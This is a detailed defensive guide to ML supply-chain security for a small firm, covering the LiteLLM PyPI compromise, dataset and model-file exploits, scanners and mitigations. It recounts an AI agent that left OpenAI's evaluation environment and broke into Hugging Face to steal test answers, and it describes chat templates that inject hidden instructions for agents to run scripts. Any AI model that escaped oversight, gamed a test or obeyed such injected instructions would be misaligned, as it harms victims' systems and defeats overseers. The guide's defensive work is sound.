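LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, ending at 11:25, and counted 46,996 downloads. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. It also puts the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, when both shorter windows would have ended. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because its own staff withdrew the packages. An engineer checking old logs should follow LiteLLM's more cautious advice and treat any installation that day between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC as suspect.

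The widely repeated victim counts for the LiteLLM supply chain attack come from CloudSEK. In August 2026, based on files the attackers had stolen, it reported that the attack had potentially exposed 434,000 build pipelines at more than 2,500 companies. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* repeated both numbers. But CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the 434,000 were captured files and events, not separate pipelines, and one pipeline can produce many of these.

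Other analyses of the same stolen material give different counts. The security company Hudson Rock obtained the archive independently and found 433,909 files, some of which it linked to 2,488 company domains, according to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026). The lower totals come from analyses of organisation lists. SOCRadar worked with 2,188 records, and Kurmi's *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (2026) used CloudSEK's published data. SOCRadar attributes the gap to differences in which records contain enough information to identify an organisation.

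Most of these organisations were probably not victims of the LiteLLM releases. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations were already in the data before 24 March, which suggests Trivy was the source, and SecurityWeek added a correction to its article. The other 103 first appeared on the day of the LiteLLM releases. The true number of LiteLLM victims could be higher, because InfoStealers describes many files of secrets that don't identify their owner. It could also be lower, because CloudSEK warns that a listing does not prove a successful compromise.

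Few victims are confirmed. The AI recruiting company Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it. The European Union's cyber-security team traced the theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account to the Trivy scanner. A small firm should therefore treat the scanners and other tools in its build system as dependencies, and control them as strictly as the packages in its product.

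### Lock files with hashes

A lock file lists the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, and the hash of each file. An engineer generates it with a free tool such as uv or pip-compile, stores it with the code and sets every machine to install only from it. If the index serves a different file, the hash does not match and the installation stops. PyPI warns that the command "pip freeze" is not a substitute, because it records versions without hashes.

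PyPI compared downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases with the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the latest version. The others limited the version in some way and so avoided the attack. Repeated automated downloads distort these counts, but limiting versions still has a large effect for a free control.

Setting up a lock file takes an hour or two, and updating it takes perhaps an hour a month. It fails when people bypass it. For example, rented GPU machines often start blank, so a setup script with one ordinary install command fetches fresh outside code for every training run. Another limit is that the lock file covers only Python packages. LiteLLM's build installed Trivy through the Linux package manager, where an engineer has to pin the version separately.

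The risk arises when packages are updated. An engineer who regenerated the lock file at 11:00 on 24 March could have recorded a malicious version with its correct hash, and every machine would then have installed that version.

### A waiting period for new releases

The remedy is to make the installer ignore releases published in the last few days. In uv, the line `exclude-newer = "P7D"` in the project's settings sets a seven-day wait. The equivalent in pip is `uploaded-prior-to = P7D`, which PyPI expected to work from pip version 26.1.

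Suppose the example firm had used this setting when its engineer updated the lock file at 11:00 on Tuesday 24 March:

1. The installer ignores every file uploaded after 11:00 on Tuesday 17 March, so it chooses an older version of LiteLLM.
2. PyPI withdraws the malicious versions at about 13:11 on the same Tuesday.
3. Version 1.82.7 would have become old enough to install at 10:39 on Tuesday 31 March. By then it has been gone for almost a week.

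The wait would also have protected against the malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, that TeamPCP published three days later. PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to withdraw them. The October LiteLLM release was available for less than two hours. A one-day wait would have been enough in all of these cases, and PyPI's example uses three days. Waiting seven days allows more time for someone to discover malware that does not crash its victims' machines.

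These cases make waiting periods look more effective than they are, because waiting works best against attacks that are found within hours. Malicious code that stayed dormant for two weeks would get through. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls waiting periods "our best defense right now", in the hope that somebody else will spot the attack first. If everyone waited, fewer people would be in a position to spot it. Researchers who scan new packages for PyPI partly reduce this problem, though the attack in March was noticed because a user's computer crashed. One small firm's decision to wait makes almost no difference to how soon an attack is discovered, so the firm may as well wait.

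### Build actions pinned to a commit

Waiting before adopting new releases would not have protected a workflow that used Trivy's action by its tag, because the code behind a months-old version number had been replaced.

Every saved change in a GitHub repository, called a commit, has a long identifier calculated from its contents. If a workflow uses this identifier instead of a tag, GitHub runs the same code even after somebody moves the tag. Pinning the firm's few workflows this way takes about an hour. PyPI recommends zizmor, a free program that finds unsafe references. Update services such as Dependabot can propose newer commits.

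A pinned action may still download the latest version of another program while it runs, so the engineer has to check for that and pin that program's version too. Reviewers should also confirm that a proposed commit belongs to a real release. Kurmi describes "imposter commits", which can be reached through the project's name but are not on any of its branches. TeamPCP used them against Trivy.

### A private mirror, or one approved image

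A private package mirror is a server between the firm's machines and PyPI. It keeps copies of packages and can apply the same rules to every laptop, build and rented GPU machine. Kurmi describes a commercial version that blocks known malicious packages and very new ones. He works for StepSecurity, which sells it, but the principle is sound.

A mirror also creates work. Many mirrors pass on whatever PyPI offers, which adds no protection, and a mirror that saved a malicious file might keep serving it after PyPI removed the original. If the firm keeps its own packages on the mirror, the installer must not look for the same names on PyPI, because doing so was the weakness behind the PyTorch incident. Engineers can bypass the mirror unless the network blocks direct downloads.

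For a firm of twelve people, a container image gives most of the benefit with less to maintain. The build system installs everything from the lock file once, tests the result and saves it as an image. Every training run then starts from that image, identified by its hash, and installs nothing. With this setup, the firm could have trained all day on 24 March without contacting PyPI. Somebody has to rebuild the image about once a month to keep it current, and a malicious package that gets into it will run every time until the next rebuild.

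### Builds that hold no secrets

All these controls are meant to keep bad code out. The firm should also set up its builds so that any bad code that gets in has little to steal.

A small firm can keep outside packages away from its credentials by separating its build jobs, as LiteLLM did after the attack. One job installs packages, runs tests and scans the code, with no credentials for the cloud, PyPI or production databases. If it needs a database, it uses a test database with invented records. A second job receives the finished image, installs no outside packages and gets a short-lived credential to store the image. This may take a day to arrange because old scripts often require every secret to be present. The separation breaks down gradually as engineers add keys to the first job, one at a time, to make tests pass. The second job also cannot detect a malicious image.

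A training job has to read the support records, so it will always have access to something valuable. The firm can help protect that data by restricting the job's outgoing connections to the few addresses that training needs. In March, this would have blocked the main route by which the malware sent out stolen data. But CloudSEK found that when the upload failed, the malware created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and put the data there. Many firms would allow connections to GitHub, but this fallback also needed a GitHub token, which a training job has no reason to hold.

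### When a fix cannot wait

Waiting also delays security fixes, which is a serious drawback because software vulnerabilities were among the main ways into the small businesses in Verizon's data. For example, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53476 · Pypi · Litellm* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let anyone read the proxy's database, and potentially the credentials the proxy manages, without logging in. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw, but a firm with an exposed proxy and a strict seven-day rule would have stayed vulnerable for a week after the fix came out.

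That week is becoming more dangerous. LiteLLM warns that attackers can use AI agents to study a published fix and work out how to exploit the flaw before users have had time to upgrade. It plans to give organizations fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them.

The two risks fall on different machines. The proxy and the customer-facing server accept requests from strangers, so a known flaw there may need a repair the same day. The training job normally accepts no connections from outside, and most of its updates can wait. The example firm can keep the seven-day rule everywhere and use a short exception procedure:

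1. **Confirm the flaw.** An engineer finds it in an independent advisory, because an attacker who controls a project can present malware as an urgent fix.
2. **Check exposure.** The engineer establishes whether the firm runs the affected version and whether a stranger can reach the vulnerable part. If not, the update waits.
3. **Look for a workaround.** For the LiteLLM flaw, changing one setting closed the route to the database. A workaround can make it safe to wait out the seven days.
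4. **Update one package.** The engineer lifts the wait for the exact version that contains the fix and regenerates the lock file. If other packages have changed too, the engineer either restores their old versions or checks them as well.
5. **Test without secrets.** The build system installs the new version in a job that holds no credentials, with outgoing connections restricted.
6. **Get a second look.** Another person compares the advisory with the lock file, approves the change and confirms that the seven-day rule is back in force.

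The procedure should take an hour or two. The update services Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period for security fixes by default, so the firm receives these proposed updates immediately. It should turn off automatic approval for them, or a new release could reach its servers without anyone following the procedure. If the only engineer is away and the flaw is serious, the founder can take the affected service offline until someone can check the fix.

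## Can a dataset attack the computer that reads it?

A lock file fixes which outside programs run on the example firm's machines, but it doesn't cover datasets. Suppose the firm decides that 20,000 support records are too few and downloads a public collection of hotel customer-service conversations from a model hub. Besides the conversations, the downloaded folder may hold a script, a settings file, compressed archives and files in specialised formats, and the program that loads the dataset may act on all of them. Whoever prepared the folder therefore has some influence over that program, which runs with the firm's permissions.

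### Scripts, templates, archives and file references

A loading script is a Python program that comes with a dataset and arranges its contents into rows. Running one lets the dataset's author do anything to the machine that a malicious package could. Hugging Face's `datasets` library dropped support for these scripts in version 4.0, but older versions and some other tools still run them. The firm can refuse any dataset that needs a loading script, though this will occasionally mean doing without a dataset it wants.

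Settings files are a less obvious danger. Some contain templates, which are text with gaps for a program to fill in, for example to generate the names of a hundred numbered files. Jinja, a template engine common in Python software, can also evaluate small expressions inside the gaps, and a skilled attacker can use one to run any Python code. Jinja has a restricted mode meant to prevent this, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* (2026) and *PYSEC-2026-1475* (2026) each describe a way out of it for anyone who controls the template. It is safer never to render a template from outside the firm. Engineers can still put outside text, such as a customer's message, into the gaps of a template they wrote themselves, because Jinja treats it as ordinary text.

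A compressed archive can expand to thousands of times its size and fill the disk. It can also contain file names or shortcuts that lead outside the folder where the worker unpacks it, so that unpacking overwrites files elsewhere. OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026) describes a variant in the datasets library. A user of a shared machine can plant a shortcut where the library is about to unpack an archive, which makes it write the contents wherever the shortcut leads. A stranger can't do this with a download alone, so the flaw matters mainly to firms whose engineers share a GPU machine.

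Datasets can also refer to other files, as when an image collection includes a list that usually gives each picture's file name. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), the datasets library up to version 5.0.0 did not check these names properly, so a crafted name could point outside the dataset's folder to any file the program could read. The library then copied that file's contents into the dataset when an engineer saved or published it. An engineer who edited and shared someone else's dataset could therefore publish one of the firm's own keys inside it.

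### How the intruder got into Hugging Face

Hugging Face's production systems include workers that open and convert the datasets people upload. In July 2026 an AI agent broke in by uploading datasets that exploited two weaknesses in this process. The agent had left the environment in which OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described both weaknesses as ways to run code. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), eleven days later. According to its more precise summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints, the first weakness only let the agent read files, and the second let it run code.

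The file-reading weakness involved HDF5, a format for large collections of scientific data. An HDF5 file doesn't have to contain its own data. It can give the location of another file that holds them. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*, from the organisation that maintains the format, sets out what happened:

1. The agent supplied a valid HDF5 file that gave, as the location of its data, files on the worker itself.
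2. The worker opened the HDF5 file, and the HDF5 library read those local files with the worker's permissions.
3. The worker returned their contents to the agent as if they were part of the dataset.

This gave the agent the worker's source code and its environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Engineers often put passwords and tokens in these variables, and Hugging Face's engineers had done so.

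Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a trusted program into using its own authority for the outsider. The HDF Group objects to the phrase "HDF5 vulnerability", because the feature dates from 1998 and worked as documented. The group has a reputation to defend, but it is right that installing a newer HDF5 library would have left a firm just as exposed. Heber (2026), the group's executive director, notes that Hugging Face fixed its own processing software instead. He also accepts that "working as designed" doesn't settle the matter, and the group is developing a mode for untrusted files that blocks such references by default.

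Callahan (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem* that the agent exploited the second weakness by putting a template in a settings field that should have held a number. Hugging Face's software rendered the template with Jinja, which let the agent run its own code on the worker.

### From one worker to several clusters

A worker that converts datasets only needs to read an upload and write a result, but this one gave the agent a way to gain much more access. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services company noze, shows how quickly that access grew on 11 July.

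The agent used the worker to collect credentials from the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine can look up details about itself and obtain tokens for its cloud identity. Any program on the machine can use this service unless somebody restricts access. The agent used these credentials to request further tokens. By 19:53 UTC it had full control of the machine running the worker, and it then installed itself on eleven machines. At 21:23 it joined the company's private network with a key it had obtained during the attack.

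At 22:43 the agent used one stolen credential to become an administrator of several clusters (groups of machines that a firm manages together). The credential belonged to a connector that the clusters shared, and a configuration error had given that connector administrator rights. This error widened the intrusion more than the HDF5 file did, since the file by itself exposed a single worker.

Callahan reports that the agent also logged in to an internal database with a permanent password from the worker's environment and gained write access to source code through a GitHub app, a program with its own permissions on GitHub. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agent still read one stored secret containing 136 keys.

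### What Hugging Face found altered

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the attack, counts 17,613 recovered actions from 9 to 13 July. The total includes preparations on other companies' systems, and the agent spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. Most of the actions failed, so the total is a better measure of how persistent the agent was than of how much damage it did.

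Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted apps, and its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. The agent had read the internal database but not written to it. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest they held solutions to the test it was taking. The agent also read records of users' searches.

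According to noze, the review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes in the source code, but the agent did open a pull request to probe the build system. The safest interpretation is that the agent could write to the code and that Hugging Face found no sign of an unauthorised change reaching users. Most of this evidence comes from Hugging Face's own investigation, which outside specialists supported.

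The result was also clean partly because the agent was looking for test answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that simulates a command without carrying it out (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). An intruder with the same access could have tried to alter models or delete data.

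### Why a list of approved addresses did not stop it

Hugging Face's loading software already had an allowlist of the web addresses from which it would fetch data. According to the security company Elastic, the agent first tried to make the worker fetch data from the metadata service, but the software blocked the request because the address was not on the list. The agent then turned to local files.

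The software checked addresses against the list only before making a web request. A worker makes no such request when it opens a file on its own disk or renders a template, so there was no address to check.

The list also had no effect outside the loading software, so once the agent could run its own code on the worker, it could contact the metadata service directly. Hugging Face has since blocked its workers' access to that service. A small firm should likewise put its network rules in a firewall outside the worker, where they apply to every program on it. A firewall does not prevent local file reads, so the worker should also hold nothing worth stealing.

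### An import procedure for the example firm

Chizhik (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Hacked* that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment and needs the same controls as for a build system. For the example firm, this means treating a new dataset much like a new package and opening it first on a disposable worker, a machine that exists for one import.

1. **Fetch without opening.** A small download job copies the dataset into an incoming folder and notes the hash of each file. It unpacks nothing and has no access to the firm's other data.
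2. **Start a blank worker.** A control script creates a small virtual machine with no cloud identity, no stored keys and a firewall that blocks every connection the machine tries to make. The script copies the files in and later copies the result out, so the worker never needs access to the bucket and cannot write to approved data.
3. **Convert.** A short program written by the firm reads the one format it expects and saves the conversations as JSON Lines, a plain text format with one record on each line. It runs no loading scripts, renders no templates, rejects references to other files and stops unpacking an archive at a fixed size.
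4. **Check the structure.** The program confirms that every record has the expected fields and no others, that number fields contain numbers, and that no message is absurdly long.
5. **Check again elsewhere.** The control script copies out one file, up to a set size, and deletes the worker. A separate job repeats the structure checks, because hostile code on the worker could have faked the first result.
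6. **Pass on only the result.** An engineer looks at the record count and a sample, then moves the plain file into the approved data. The originals stay in the incoming folder in case someone needs to investigate them, and no other job reads them.

The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of this design:

| What the agent did at Hugging Face | What would happen on the disposable worker |
|---|---|
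| Read the worker's environment variables | The read might succeed, but it would return no passwords or tokens |
| Ran code through a template | The firm's program renders no templates; code that got in another way could spoil this one import |
| Collected credentials from the metadata service | The machine has no cloud identity, so there are no credentials to collect |
| Opened an internal database | The worker has no password for it, and the firewall blocks the connection |
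| Sent data out through public websites | The firewall blocks the connection |

An engineer can probably build this in a day or two, and each import then costs a few cents of machine time and takes a few minutes. A firm that imports data twice a year can skip the automation and follow the steps by hand on a rented machine. A container with its network switched off is also an option and starts faster. But containers share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw there can let hostile code escape, so the host should not be an engineer's laptop or the training machine.

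The most likely cause of failure is someone taking a shortcut. An engineer who wants a quick look might open the archive on a laptop that is logged in to the cloud account. Or someone might give the worker that opens the files a token to download a private dataset, when that token belongs in the download job, which never opens them. A less visible mistake is to point the training script at the dataset's original name on the hub. The loading library then fetches the untouched version and opens it on the GPU machine.

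The firm's own records need some of the same care. Their text arrives from the helpdesk system in a known format, but customers can attach spreadsheets, archives and images to a support ticket. The copying script should leave these attachments behind unless the chatbot needs them, in which case they go through the disposable worker too. Spreadsheet programs can treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so engineers should review samples in a text editor.

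These steps protect the machine and the data already on it, but a well-formed record with a harmful answer will pass every check.

### What a small firm should infer

Hugging Face is far more exposed than the example firm because it accepts datasets from the public and opens them automatically, while the firm chooses a few each year. The agent also had an unusual reason to attack, since it was trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards to measure what they could do. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns against using one case to estimate how often agents will attack this way.

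The weaknesses that the agent exploited are more instructive than the agent itself. In a passage reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company lists unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials, and says a capable human could have exploited them too. A small firm can have all four on a single machine. If an engineer opens a downloaded dataset on a rented GPU machine that holds a permanent key to the whole cloud account, an attacker needs to read only one file to control the account. The agent needed a long chain of steps to get comparable control at Hugging Face.

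Automation makes such mistakes more dangerous because an agent can try thousands of routes with little effort and return to the ones that looked promising. The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday, and Hugging Face's security team cut off the agent's access on the Monday. The example firm has nobody on duty at weekends, so it should favour limits that work without supervision. It can start by removing stored keys and any unneeded cloud identity from whichever machine opens outside files. This takes about an hour and can be done before the full import procedure is ready.

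## What can be hidden in a downloaded model file?

The example firm needs an outside model to build its chatbot, though it can do without outside datasets. Like a dataset, a model arrives as a folder of several files, often from the same hub. The firm can extract the plain text from a dataset and ignore everything else, but it has to keep most of a model's folder because the training program needs those files to rebuild the model in memory.

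### What the loader does with each part

An engineer might load the starting model with transformers, Hugging Face's free library for training and running models. Given the model's name, a single command downloads the folder and returns a working model. The library handles the files in that folder in quite different ways.

| Part | What it contains | What the loader does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusted | Reads them as data or, in the pickle format, carries out instructions stored with them |
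| Configuration | Settings such as the type of model and the number of layers | Reads them as data, then uses them to choose which code to run |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into pieces | Reads them as data, unless the folder supplies a tokenizer written in Python |
| Chat template | A short program that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives | Runs it whenever the software prepares a conversation for the model |
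| Optional code | Python files for model designs that the library doesn't support | Runs them if the user has allowed remote code |

The weights take up nearly all of a downloaded model's space, often many gigabytes, while the configuration and chat template are usually short text files. Several attacks that researchers reported in 2026 used these small files.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

*DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) divides model formats into code-based and data-based ones. Pickle, Python's general method for saving objects, is code-based. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader carries out to rebuild the saved object. These instructions can import a function from any package on the machine and call it. This is how a legitimate file reassembles a model's layers, but an attacker can use it to run system commands with the permissions of whoever opened the file. The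 commands run during loading, before anyone uses the model.

PyTorch, the training library that most often produces these files, has opened them in a "weights-only" mode by default since version 2.6. This mode limits the danger by permitting only a short list of functions, but researchers have found ways around it.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A firm that refuses pickle will therefore reject some legitimate models.

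A Safetensors file contains only data, with no instructions for a loader to carry out. Its header lists the model's tensors (blocks of numbers) and where each one begins and ends, and the numbers themselves follow. The loader rejects a file if the listed tensors don't exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end. Someone could still encode a program in the least significant digits of the weights, as researchers showed in 2021, but it would do nothing until other software extracted it.

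Safetensors only prevents a weights file from running code chosen by its author when the file is opened. It doesn't protect against a hostile template, configuration or Python file in the same folder, show who made the model, or reveal a backdoor in the weights. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that sharing only weights shifts trust to the model's architecture, preprocessing code and dependencies, which the user still has to get from somewhere.

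GGUF is data-based too. It is popular with people who run models on their own computers because one file holds the settings, the tokenizer, the chat template and the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama read the parts that the header lists and ignore anything after the last tensor. An attacker can therefore append a program to the file without affecting how the model loads.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

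*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Malspark, a security research project, ran the scan on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The title overstates the harm, because one person can download a model several times and downloading one of these files did not infect a computer.

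An account named Mir2k published two of the models, on 22 and 24 November, with a Windows remote-control program placed after the last tensor. On 26 November the account replaced the models' original, clean chat templates with ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, Windows' command language. A user who pasted that line into a terminal would unpack and start the hidden program. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

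The other three models came from an account named timdedid and targeted AI agents. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction, hidden from the user, to download and run a script. An agent without permission to run commands could not have carried out the instruction.

Both templates added text to a conversation, which the template engine is designed to let them do, so preventing templates from breaking out of the engine would not have helped. Models in other formats carry the same kind of template, usually in a separate file. For the example firm, a hostile template could add a false refund policy to every customer's conversation without changing the weights' approved hash. If the firm also used the template to format its 20,000 support records for training, the false policy could end up in the new weights.

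Five malicious models among 3,273,389 Hugging Face repositories is about one in 655,000. All five were GGUF models, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so the rate among those is about one in 45,000. Other searches have found higher rates. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one that collected 91 malicious models from about 760,000, or roughly one in 8,000, and another that found 14 in 12,793. These studies looked for different things in different samples, so they don't show whether Hugging Face is becoming safer.

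All such rates are minimums, because a scan finds only what its rules cover. Malspark's tool examines chat templates and places in a GGUF file where data can be hidden, but it does not test whether the weights contain a backdoor. A search of the templates one day earlier would also have found nothing wrong with Mir2k's, although the hidden program was already there. The risk also varies between users. All five models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their tendency to refuse requests, so people looking for such models faced a much higher risk than a firm downloading a major developer's official release.

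Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies hosted elsewhere. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German security article, found one of the files still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. The SHA-256 hash listed by Ollama matched the one Malspark had published, which was enough to identify the file without downloading it.

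### Models that come with their own code

Some new model designs need Python code that the transformers library doesn't yet include, so their publishers put it in the model's folder. The library runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, which allows a stranger's program to run when the model is loaded.

On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog found an account publishing fake models that stole credentials this way. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the first of these models, which posed as a version of Meta's Llama. Its configuration file pointed the library to malicious Python files, which collected passwords and tokens from the machine before the library read any weights. The folder also held two malicious pickle files and a template that tried to escape the restrictions of the template engine.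 Current PyTorch blocks those pickles by default, and transformers' restricted template engine blocks the template, but neither defence stops the Python files if the user has allowed remote code.

An AI agent had built the model, and it tested the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. The test published the agent's API key and database password, which is how JFrog learned so much about the agent. Five hours later the account published a second fake model, which had no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning on it, and a pickle scanner would have had no pickle file to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

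The malicious code uploaded what it stole to a Hugging Face repository. A firm that lets its training machines contact only a few approved addresses would very probably include Hugging Face among them. ThreatRoundup suggests allowing downloads from Hugging Face while blocking uploads, but this needs a proxy that can inspect requests. A small firm can more easily fetch models in a separate job and give the training machine no access to Hugging Face.

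The security company Pluto Security had found a larger campaign in October. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report, describes 31 repositories on seven accounts that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 models. Together they had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 for a single repository. That repository contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's processors. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The campaign again relied on users allowing remote code, and the hub's automatic scanners missed it.

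Pluto Security warned that a download does not necessarily mean an infection. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which suggests that few machines ran the miner for long. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but the attacker put up another 19 repositories within days. A later version of the malware could escape from a container and take over the host machine, which is a good reason to use a virtual machine when loading an unfamiliar model for the first time.

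A model's popularity is poor evidence of who published it. In May 2026 a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model almost word for word. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) reports that its loading script installed a program that stole credentials from Windows computers. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and had 244,000 downloads before its removal. Claw Times reports that HiddenLayer, the company that exposed it, thought automated accounts had supplied most of its 667 likes and that the download count might also be false. An engineer who chose the most popular search result could have picked the fake over the original.

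### How a configuration file ran code

Keeping remote code off would have stopped the Python files in the JFrog and Pluto cases. It works only if the library checks the setting every time it is about to run outside code, and for about six months transformers did not. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* explains the flaw, which has the catalogue number CVE-2026-4372:

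1. An attacker publishes a model whose configuration file has one extra field. The field contains the name of a second repository, which the attacker also controls.
2. An engineer loads the model in the normal way, with remote code off. The library copies every field from the file into its own settings, including one that its developers had meant for internal use.
3. That setting selects the code for part of the model's calculations. The library takes the repository's name to mean a faster replacement for this code.
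4. It downloads the replacement and runs it, without checking whether the engineer has allowed remote code.

The model then works normally and the engineer sees no warning. A reviewer who opened the configuration file would have seen a technical-looking name among a dozen others. The library that read the file made it dangerous, and the same file is harmless when read by version 5.3.0 of the library, released on 4 March 2026.

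Sources differ on who was exposed. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists all versions before 5.3.0. Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, says the vulnerable code first appeared in version 4.56.0 and was dangerous only if an optional package called kernels was installed. The narrower account is more convincing because it identifies the change that introduced the problem. The remedy is the same either way. An engineer can also search saved configuration files for the field `_attn_implementation_internal`, which should not appear in a downloaded model.

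A lock file would have kept the version with this flaw in place. The public advisory appeared 81 days after the fix, and until then the only notice was a brief item in the release notes, so a firm that waited for a security warning would have stayed vulnerable. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations. The monthly update recommended earlier for Python packages would have worked better. With a seven-day wait and a monthly rebuild, the example firm would have had version 5.3.0 by about mid-April, even without knowing about the flaw.

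Other libraries have had similar faults. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. One arose because the library checked a repository in one request and loaded the code in another, about 0.3 seconds later. An attacker who changed the repository in between could get past the check. Requesting one exact revision prevents this, because both requests then return the same files. But another fault skipped the check when the library loaded a copy from the local disk, so a firm with its own copy still had to install version 0.38.0. PyTorch's weights-only mode and the safe mode of Keras, another AI library, also had flaws in 2025 that let a maliciously crafted model run code.

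Pluto Security concludes that engineers should treat loading a model as running code, regardless of the safety settings. The company sells security services, but its advice is well supported, since four widely used libraries had the same kind of failure in less than two years.

### What a scanner's verdict is worth

A model scanner examines a file and reports whether it looks dangerous. Hugging Face runs several on its public models and shows the results, so the example firm gets some scanning for free. An engineer still has to decide how much to conclude from a warning, or from the lack of one.

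Most scanners for pickle files compare the functions a file would import with a list of dangerous or trusted ones. Qin and colleagues tested three of these scanners on popular models they had established were harmless. Their own tool, DITTO, follows a file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then uses automated analysis to judge each function's purpose. PickleBall analyzes the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which operations a harmless model needs, and blocks the rest during loading.

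| Tool | How it judges a model | Harmless models it flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Lists of dangerous and trusted functions | 177 of 706 (25%) |
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 4% of those it could scan, but it could scan only 70% |
| Fickling | List of trusted functions | Over 99% of those it could scan |
| PickleBall | Permitted operations, worked out for each library | 51 of 252 (20%) |
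| DITTO | The purpose of each function in context | About 0.7% of 959 |

The samples differ, so the table is only a rough ranking, but it shows how easily a careful tool becomes useless in practice. Hugging Face had marked 21 of the popular files "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues classed all of them as harmless. PickleBall refused 36 of 51 models from YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. An engineer who gets warnings like these will soon learn to ignore them.

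False alarms matter more when real attacks are rare. Suppose one pickle model in 10,000 is malicious and a scanner catches it. At PickleScan's false-alarm rate, about 2,500 harmless models would also trigger a warning, so any given warning would almost certainly be false. DITTO would produce far fewer false warnings, about 70, but a firm would still need someone who can investigate them. A clean result also adds little information, because nearly every model was harmless to begin with.

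Attacks designed to get past scanners matter most, and they often succeed. Pradhan and colleagues built three kinds of malicious pickle model and tested them against ten scanners and four model hubs. The most effective kind got past the scanners 63% of the time, and one example of it also evaded PyTorch's weights-only mode. In the same comparison, six of eight tools caught an earlier published attack. Scanner developers add rules for attacks they know about, so a scanner's results on older attacks are little help in predicting how well it will detect new ones.

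DITTO detected all 92 malicious models in its test. These used attacks from earlier research and one type that the team had discovered itself, so they were not a random sample of attacks. Even with a random sample of that size, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%. An attacker who has the tool can keep adjusting a file until it passes.

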